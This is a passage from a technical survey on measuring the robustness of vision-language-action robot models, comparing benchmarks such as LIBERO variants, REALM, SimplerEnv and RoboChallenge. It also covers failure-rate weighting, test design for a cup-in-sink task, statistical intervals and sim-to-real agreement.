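In VLA-GAUGE, all 12 models failed completely in 27 ordinary scenes and 56 scenes with combined changes. Xiao and colleagues set aside 17 of these 83 scenes for testing and collected successful runs for the other 66. People steered the arm with a 3D mouse in 21 scenes, and software replayed movements in 45. All 66 were therefore solvable, but a rule like Q-DEG's, which drops scenes without a success, would have discarded them even if a success by any of the 12 models had counted.

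The proof is strongest for the 21 scenes that people solved. For the other 45, Xiao and colleagues don't say whether the action noise stayed on during the replays. If it was off, the replays show only that the arm could complete the task without that noise.

A tester could use all three in order of effort, starting with existing runs of other models, then the planner, then a person for the remaining scenes. Scenes that none of the three solves belong in a separate list, since some may be very hard rather than impossible.

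### Common changes and rare ones

Benchmarks usually give each kind of change a weight that depends on how many scenes the designers made. To estimate how often a robot will fail for its owner, each condition should count as often as it occurs:

$$F = \sum_i w_i f_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the share of runs that take place under condition $i$ and $f_i$ is the failure rate there. The following figures are invented.

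| Light in the kitchen | Share of runs | Failure rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 70% | 5% | 3.5 points |
| Evening lamp | 25% | 12% | 3.0 points |
| Low sun on the worktop | 4.9% | 40% | 2.0 points |
| Emergency light in a power cut | 0.1% | 90% | 0.1 points |

The owner would see a failure rate of about 8.6 per cent, whereas a simple average of the four rates is almost 37 per cent. The weights also help decide what to fix first, because removing the failures under the evening lamp would lower the owner's failure rate more than removing those in a power cut.

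None of the systems above measures these shares. A developer could estimate them by recording brightness, camera position and clutter in a few kitchens for several weeks. The estimates would be specific to those kitchens, but even rough ones are better than assuming that rare conditions, such as a power cut, are as common as daylight.

Rare conditions are still worth testing for at least three reasons. First, some failures do much more damage than others, such as dropping a glass rather than leaving it on the worktop. Second, if 1,000 robots each do 50 jobs a day, a condition that occurs in one job in 1,000 comes up 50 times a day. Third, an extreme test can expose a weakness that also causes occasional trouble in ordinary scenes, such as a model recognising cups mainly by their colour.

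Random sampling is inefficient for studying such rare conditions. If a condition occurs once in 1,000 runs, a tester would need about 100,000 runs, or 550 hours at VLATest's speed, to see it 100 times. Generating the condition on purpose gives 100 runs in 33 minutes. The tester should then report these results separately from the ordinary failure rate, or weight them by how often the condition occurs when including them in that rate.

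### A cup in a sink

Suppose a developer wants to test the instruction "put the cup in the sink". The arm stands beside the sink and reaches 70 cm, and its gripper opens to 10 cm. One camera hangs on a bracket a metre above the worktop and another sits on the wrist. The ranges for this imaginary kitchen might be as follows.

| Factor | Range | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cup position | 20 to 60 cm from the arm's base, at least 6 cm from the wall | At full stretch the arm can't turn its gripper, and close to the wall a finger doesn't fit behind the cup |
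| Handle direction | any | People put cups down any way round |
| Type of cup | 15 mugs and glasses, up to 9 cm wide | Wider ones don't fit the gripper |
| Other objects | 0 to 6, at least 5 cm from the cup's edge, no second cup | The finger needs room, and a second cup would make "the cup" ambiguous |
| Sink contents | empty to half full, with a free space 15 cm across | People leave dishes in the sink, but the cup has to fit |
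| Brightness | a quarter of normal to four times normal, drawn evenly in doublings | Covers an evening lamp and a sunny window, subject to measurements in the kitchen |
| Main camera | turned by up to 3 degrees and moved by up to 2 cm | A knock that nobody notices; 3 degrees shifts the centre of the view by about 5 cm |
| Direction of commands | up to 2 degrees off | Slight miscalibration; a 40 cm movement ends 1.4 cm from its target |
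| Wording | 50 requests collected from users | Real phrasing, without requests such as "wash the cup" that set another goal |
| Time limit | 1.3 times a human operator's time | In LIBERO-X, more time than this hardly helped |

The developer would first run the planner on every scene and give an operator the ones it can't solve. The operator should also try a sample of the darkest and brightest scenes, using only the robot's cameras, because the planner can't detect whether the cup is visible.

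The main test could then use 1,000 scenes that vary all the factors together, each as often as it varies in the kitchen. That would measure a 10 per cent failure rate to within about two percentage points. The developer could look for the causes of the failures by rerunning the failed scenes and a sample of the passed ones, changing one factor at a time. Repeating some scenes unchanged would show how much the results vary by chance.

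Testers could do a separate set of 100 runs for each rare condition, such as glare from a steel sink, a single light at a twentieth of the normal brightness, or a cup still full of coffee. The full cup needs an extra check for spills.

A person's hand in the sink belongs in neither set, because the robot should now stop instead of finishing the task. A test that rewards finishing would reward the wrong behaviour, so this case needs a separate test, which the robot passes by keeping the cup away from the hand.

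## Which gaps hold across models and on real robots

In VLATest, the models kept 34.0 per cent of their successes when the camera moved. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues measured an average success rate of 58.3 per cent for six newer models in LIBERO-Plus's camera scenes. Camera robustness may have improved, but these figures aren't comparable because the tasks and camera changes differed. The first is also a percentage of the models' successes before the camera moved, while the second is a percentage of all attempts.

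### Why the percentages don't compare

*RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) shows how much the choice of measure matters. It tested a GR00T model on long household tasks, with 80 pairs of unchanged and altered runs per setting. Under its mildest lighting change, the robot passed both runs in 52 pairs and failed both in 15. It passed only the unchanged run in 7 pairs and only the altered run in 6. These 80 pairs give four quite different impressions:

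| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate in altered scenes | 58 of 80 | 72.5% |
| Retention rate, as in VLATest | 52 of 59 | 88.1% |
| Altered success rate divided by the unchanged one | 58 ÷ 59 | 98.3% |
| Drop in success rate | 59 of 80 minus 58 of 80 | 1.25 points |

*REALM* (Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues, 2025) gives partial credit for each stage of a task that a robot completes. A robot that reaches, grasps and lifts a cup but never brings it near the sink has completed three of five stages and scores 0.6. Most other studies would count this run as a failure.

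VLA models usually output scaled numbers, which a separate set of statistics converts into physical movements, so the same network can behave differently in two laboratories that use different statistics. Tai (2026), in *Same Weights, Different Robot*, replayed recorded LIBERO-Goal demonstrations using statistics from a related dataset, and successes fell from 28 of 28 to 2. No model was running, so the conversion alone caused the failures. A team would notice an error this large, but a smaller mismatch could be mistaken for a lack of robustness. Something similar might explain why π0's camera scores differ so much between LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-RIG.

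For these reasons, it is safer to compare which changes do the most harm within each study than to compare percentages between studies.

### Seven models under the same 22 changes

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems by testing seven models on the same 40 LIBERO tasks with the same 22 changes, each at three strengths. Each model made 200 runs in unchanged scenes and 13,200 in altered ones.

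| Model | Success, unchanged | Success, altered |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0% | 62.7% |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5% | 59.5% |
| CogACT | 94.0% | 58.3% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 95.0% | 57.4% |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0% | 49.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5% | 48.6% |
| UniVLA | 79.0% | 39.7% |

In unchanged scenes, AVA-VLA completed two more runs out of 200 than CogACT, which is too small a difference to show that it was better. In altered scenes, it scored 8.7 points lower. That gap is much more reliable, but roughly a third of it comes from a single change, in which Chen, Li and colleagues add irrelevant clauses to the instruction. With two such clauses, AVA-VLA completed 1.5 per cent of its runs and CogACT 65.5 per cent. The overall score gives all 22 changes equal weight, so the gap would be smaller for a robot owner who gives short instructions.

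Some changes lowered every model's performance. When a shape blocked part of the image, the models kept on average 33 per cent of their normal performance, and when commands reached the arm late, they kept 48 per cent. Other changes affected some models much more than others. Under motion blur, UniVLA kept 2 per cent of its normal performance, while TBD-VLA kept about 68 per cent.

Several models did better under stronger changes than under milder ones. π0.5 succeeded in 75.5 per cent of runs with one added object, 82 per cent with three and 93 per cent with five. With 200 runs for each number of objects, this rise is far too large to be due to chance, and it is hard to see why clutter would help.

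A second odd result may have the same cause. Compressing the camera image at JPEG quality 90 barely changes how it looks, but π0.5's success rate fell from 97 to 74.5 per cent. Changing the brightness gave 74, 75 and 74.5 per cent at the three strengths. Since the drop was already present at the lowest strength and did not grow, something other than brightness probably caused it.

The time limit is one possible explanation. LIBERO-MOR stops runs after 220 steps, whereas LIBERO's developers allowed up to 600. Ten of the 40 tasks are long, so if the limit cut off most of them, the best possible score would be about 75 per cent. π0.5 scored 97 per cent in unchanged scenes, so those runs must then have had more time, although the paper describes a single limit. The 93 per cent score with five added objects doesn't fit this explanation unless those runs also had more time. Running every change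 at zero strength would show whether the altered runs differ from the unchanged ones in anything besides the change itself.

Until someone does this, the decline from the mildest to the strongest setting is better evidence than the drop from the unchanged scenes. Between those two settings, π0.5's success rate did not fall when the brightness changed, but it fell from 68.5 to 31.5 per cent when the camera was shifted and from 72.5 per cent to zero when the image was out of focus.

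LIBERO-MOR also contradicts LIBERO-RIG on errors in the arm's reported pose, which were almost harmless in LIBERO-RIG but the second most harmful change in LIBERO-MOR. UniVLA still completed 55 per cent of its LIBERO-MOR runs when zeros replaced all the information about the arm's state, so it evidently makes little use of that information. Noise in the gripper's pose should therefore have had little effect, but UniVLA completed only 11 per cent of its runs when that noise was strongest. The noise may have reached the controller as well as the model. In LIBERO-RIG, pose errors were much more harmful when they also reached the controller.

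### How much is chance

If a robot succeeds in 10 of 100 runs, its true success rate could easily be 6 or 17 per cent. A common way to calculate the range is the Wilson interval. For an observed success rate $\hat p$ in $n$ runs, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z$ = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence.

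| Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 1.8 to 40.4% |
| 10 of 100 | 5.5 to 17.4% |
| 100 of 1,000 | 8.3 to 12.0% |

Real-robot studies often make only ten runs per condition, so they can detect a collapse but not a moderate loss.

Pairing the runs helps because only pairs with different outcomes carry information about a change's effect. In *RoboCasa-Shift*, the medium camera change turned 21 successes into failures and 6 failures into successes. If the change had no effect, a split this uneven would occur about 6 times in 1,000. The strongest lighting change turned 10 successes into failures and 8 failures into successes, which is no evidence of harm. Fewer runs succeeded under the medium camera change (44 of 80) than under the strongest camera change (48 of 80), but that difference could well be luck.

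On real robots, people add another source of variation because they have to put the objects back after every run. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a service that lets developers run their models remotely on ten real robots, and reports that the measured success rate can range from 0 to 100 per cent with the same model, task and objects. In one experiment, testers who had developed the models got better results by placing a box where earlier runs had gone well, though their placements seemed to follow no pattern, while testers new to the task got unstable results.

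RoboChallenge now overlays a reference photograph on the live camera image, and the tester moves the objects until the two match. This makes results more repeatable, but each model's score then depends on a fixed set of starting positions.

### Does SimplerEnv predict real results?

Li and colleagues compared six models on Google's robot and in SimplerEnv. The correlation between real and simulated success rates, where 1 would be perfect, was 0.924 with visual matching, which imitates the real room, and 0.778 with variant aggregation, which varies the scene.

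They also introduced a measure of how badly a simulator misorders models. If $R_i$ is model $i$'s real success rate and $S_i$ its simulated one, the error for a pair is

$$V_{ij} = |R_i - R_j| \ \text{ if the simulator reverses their order, otherwise } 0.$$

The final score averages each model's largest ranking error. When two models are ranked in the wrong order, the error is the difference between their real success rates, so reversing models with rates of 60 and 50 per cent gives an error of 0.10. The score was 0.056 for visual matching and 0.143 for variant aggregation.

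These are good results, but the six models were fairly easy to rank because their real success rates varied widely. At picking up a Coke can, the rates ranged from 13 per cent for a barely trained RT-1 to 92 per cent. Simulated success rates can also be far from the real ones even when the ranking is correct. The fully trained RT-1 succeeded in 87 per cent of real drawer runs but in 32 per cent of simulated runs under variant aggregation.

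Li and colleagues also tested perturbations on two versions of RT-1. New plain table colours reduced success on average by 4 per cent on the real robot and 2 per cent in the simulator, while patterned ones reduced it by 25 and 24 per cent. In simulation, they also found that Octo was unusually sensitive to the colour of the robot's arm. When they wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo's performance again dropped more than RT-1-X's. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because they found the weakness in simulation before anyone tested it on the real arm.

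Later results are less favourable. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators with 1,115 runs on a real Franka arm, using π0, π0-FAST, π0.5 and two versions of GR00T. The table shows how closely each simulator's ranking of the five models matched their ranking on the real arm, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

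| Kind of change | SimplerEnv | REALM | VLA-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, contrast and lighting | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Layout | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Wording | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Unseen objects | not tested | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.58 |

With only five models, a random order would score 0.70 or more about 12 per cent of the time, so a single cell is weak evidence. The real-robot ranking is also uncertain, because each model made only five real runs for each task and kind of change. SimplerEnv's average on the misordering measure was 0.128, close to the 0.143 that Li and colleagues found for variant aggregation, so its performance may have changed less than the drop from 0.924 to about 0.40 suggests. Li and colleagues also built SimplerEnv for two other robots.

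*Toward Visually Realistic Simulation* (2026) likewise found mixed results for SimplerEnv, with a correlation of 0.886 in one set of comparisons and −0.271 in another. A VLATest score in SimplerEnv is therefore reasonable evidence that a model has a weakness, but poor evidence about which of two similar models will do better on a real robot.

REALM's own validation compared nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated runs, covering three models, seven tasks and five perturbations. Progress in simulation correlated strongly with progress on the real robot under each perturbation. *A Practical Recipe* found that fine-tuning the models on ten simulated demonstrations per task improved REALM's agreement with the real robot. With 20 demonstrations, however, REALM reflected how harmful the perturbations were relative to one another less accurately than it did without fine-tuning, perhaps because the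 models had begun to memorise the simulated tasks.

### Which changes do the most harm

The next table ranks the perturbations in each of five studies by how much harm they did. For *JevVLA* (2026), it uses the baseline model's results on the LIBERO-Plus scenes. The REALM row leaves out nine of that study's 15 perturbations.

| Study | Tested on | Order, from most to least harmful |
|---|---|---|
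| *LIBERO-Plus* | simulator, ten models | camera, start pose, image noise, layout, wording, lighting, background |
| *JevVLA* | simulator, one model | start pose, camera, wording, image noise, layout, lighting, background |
| *REALM* | simulator, three models | unseen objects, object position, added objects, camera, lighting, blur and contrast |
| *A Practical Recipe* | real arm, five models | unseen objects, layout, wording, blur and lighting |
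| Li and colleagues | both, two models | camera and table texture, then lighting and added objects |

**Unseen objects.** The studies agree more on this gap than on any other. Success rates fell sharply with unseen objects in VLATest, and REALM ranks them as the largest gap. On the real arm, they did the most harm of the four kinds of change for all five models. LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-MOR keep the target objects the same, so their overall scores leave out what may be the largest gap.

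**Start pose.** In LIBERO-based tests, changing the start pose is consistently among the most damaging changes, with exceptions such as ΔWAM. The six models in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* averaged 60.4 per cent success with changes to the robot and 58.3 per cent with changes to the camera, and five of the six did worst on one of these two. None of the real-robot experiments in this section varied the start pose separately, so it is unclear how far this gap carries over to real robots.

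**Lighting.** Most studies place it near the bottom. In REALM it ranks 14th of 15, and its measured effect may be mostly noise. The ranking uses the typical size of the difference in progress, whether up or down:

$$\text{RMSD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{MT}\sum_{m,t}\left(r_{m,t}^{\text{altered}} - r_{m,t}^{\text{unchanged}}\right)^2},$$

where $r_{m,t}$ is the average progress of model $m$ on task $t$ over 25 runs, $M$ is the number of models and $T$ the number of tasks. If progress had a standard deviation of 0.4 between runs, this formula would give about 0.11 with no change to the scene at all. REALM reports values of at least 0.12 for its visual changes.

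Lighting changes can still lower success rates, however. *Leap-VLA* reports that its model did worst on the lighting (53.5 per cent) and background (55.6 per cent) categories of LIBERO-Plus. In *Ego Guidance* (2026), π0.5 on a real robot succeeded in 18 of 20 runs under normal conditions, 12 of 20 with changed lighting and 9 of 20 with a changed background. If lighting had no effect, a gap as large as the one for lighting would occur by chance about one time in 15.

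The studies seem to conflict on added objects, which were the least harmful change in LIBERO-MOR but the third most harmful in REALM. The objects' appearance and position probably explain much of the difference. In *Ego Guidance*, π0.5's success across two tasks fell from 90 to 35 per cent when testers put a carrot beside the cucumber the robot had to move and extra flowers beside the target flower. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) found a severe drop on real robots with a "same-position distractor", and links it to models relying on familiar layouts. VLATest found that an added object's similarity to the target had no effect, but the models it tested were older and failed most scenes anyway.

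The effect of rewording an instruction depends mainly on who chooses the words, as the searches over instructions showed. On the real arm in *A Practical Recipe*, rewording instructions did less harm on average than changing the layout. But it changed how the five models ranked, with GR00T N1.7 first under blur and lighting changes and fourth under reworded instructions.

There is little evidence from real robots. Guo and colleagues disturbed the motor calibration of a real Fairino arm and the communication with it, and the models without their robustness training gripped imprecisely and sometimes knocked over the bowl. In simulation, delayed commands reduced all seven models in LIBERO-MOR to between 42 and 59 per cent of their normal performance. As with the delay in LIBERO-RIG's pilot test, this drop may be due more to the control software than to the model.

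### Camera changes depend on the training data

Camera changes cause the largest or nearly the largest performance drops in LIBERO-based tests, but they rank eighth in REALM, where they sometimes improved task progress. The models in REALM had trained on DROID, a collection of real-robot recordings with unusually varied camera positions, whereas the demonstrations in each LIBERO task share one viewpoint. The large drops in LIBERO-based tests may therefore come more from LIBERO's training data than from a general weakness of VLA models.

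However, varied training views don't solve the problem for every task. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) trained a model on several views and tested it on a real robot with new camera positions. The robot succeeded in 5 of 30 runs of a task with a headphone stand, and a new training method raised this to 14. With the new method, it succeeded in all 30 runs of a task with a laptop lid. The headphones require precise alignment, and their distance is hard to judge from an unfamiliar angle.

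Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) show in *RoboARC* how a camera mismatch can hide a model's abilities. They ran the DROID version of π0.5 on physical puzzles they had built in a simulator, such as guiding a part through a narrow gap. The gripper came within 3 cm of the object in 0 of 24 runs with the puzzles' own cameras, and in 7 of 24 with DROID's camera poses. If the cameras made no difference, a gap this large would arise in about 1 in 100 experiments.

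Familiar camera poses helped the robot find the object but not finish the task. In the main experiment, π0.5 and three other VLA models used DROID's camera poses, and none solved any of the 18 puzzles. GPT-6 Astra, a language model that wrote its own control programs and also received depth images, solved them in 43 per cent of its runs, so the puzzles were solvable. If a VLA model fails with a new camera, testers should therefore first try the camera poses from its training data, to separate the effect of the camera from the difficulty of the task.

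### Why steady outputs don't guarantee steady runs

Yakefu and colleagues, by contrast, altered or partly covered the images in one input from a typical run and found that the models' planned movements stayed largely the same. This matched their impression that changes in the background or surroundings hardly affect results, so they don't control lighting or small camera shifts in RoboChallenge.

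The experiment tests only one moment, while a robot acts on its own earlier mistakes. Suppose the altered image adds an error of $b$ to every movement, and the model corrects a share $k$ of its accumulated error each time it sees a new image. The gripper's error then develops as

$$e_{t+1} = (1-k)\,e_t + b.$$

Two planned movements that differ by $b$ = 2 mm would look almost identical on a graph. If the gripper picks up that error with every movement and the model corrects a fifth of its total error each time ($k$ = 0.2), the gripper never drifts more than 1 cm. If the model corrects nothing ($k$ = 0), the gripper is 10 cm off after 50 movements. Comparing outputs for one input can reveal $b$ but not $k$, and whether the robot reaches the can depends on $k$.

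The moment chosen for the test matters too, because a two-millimetre deviation is harmless while the arm crosses an empty table but can ruin a grasp. Testing a single input from the middle of a run can't show whether the gripper would close too early a few seconds later.

Complete runs on real robots contradict the general claim. In *LIBERO-VPro*, π0.5 and a second model made 200 real runs, ten for each combination of model, task and condition. Both did well under normal conditions and much worse under most visual changes, such as conflicting evidence from the two cameras. But π0.5 still completed one of the two tasks when the main camera lagged by one planning cycle, so some disturbances are harmless.

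The models in RoboChallenge may also be more robust than most, because developers can fine-tune them on up to 1,000 demonstrations of each task recorded on the same robots. RoboChallenge could test its claim on its own equipment by running a model 50 times with normal images and 50 times with images altered throughout each run, using matched starting positions.
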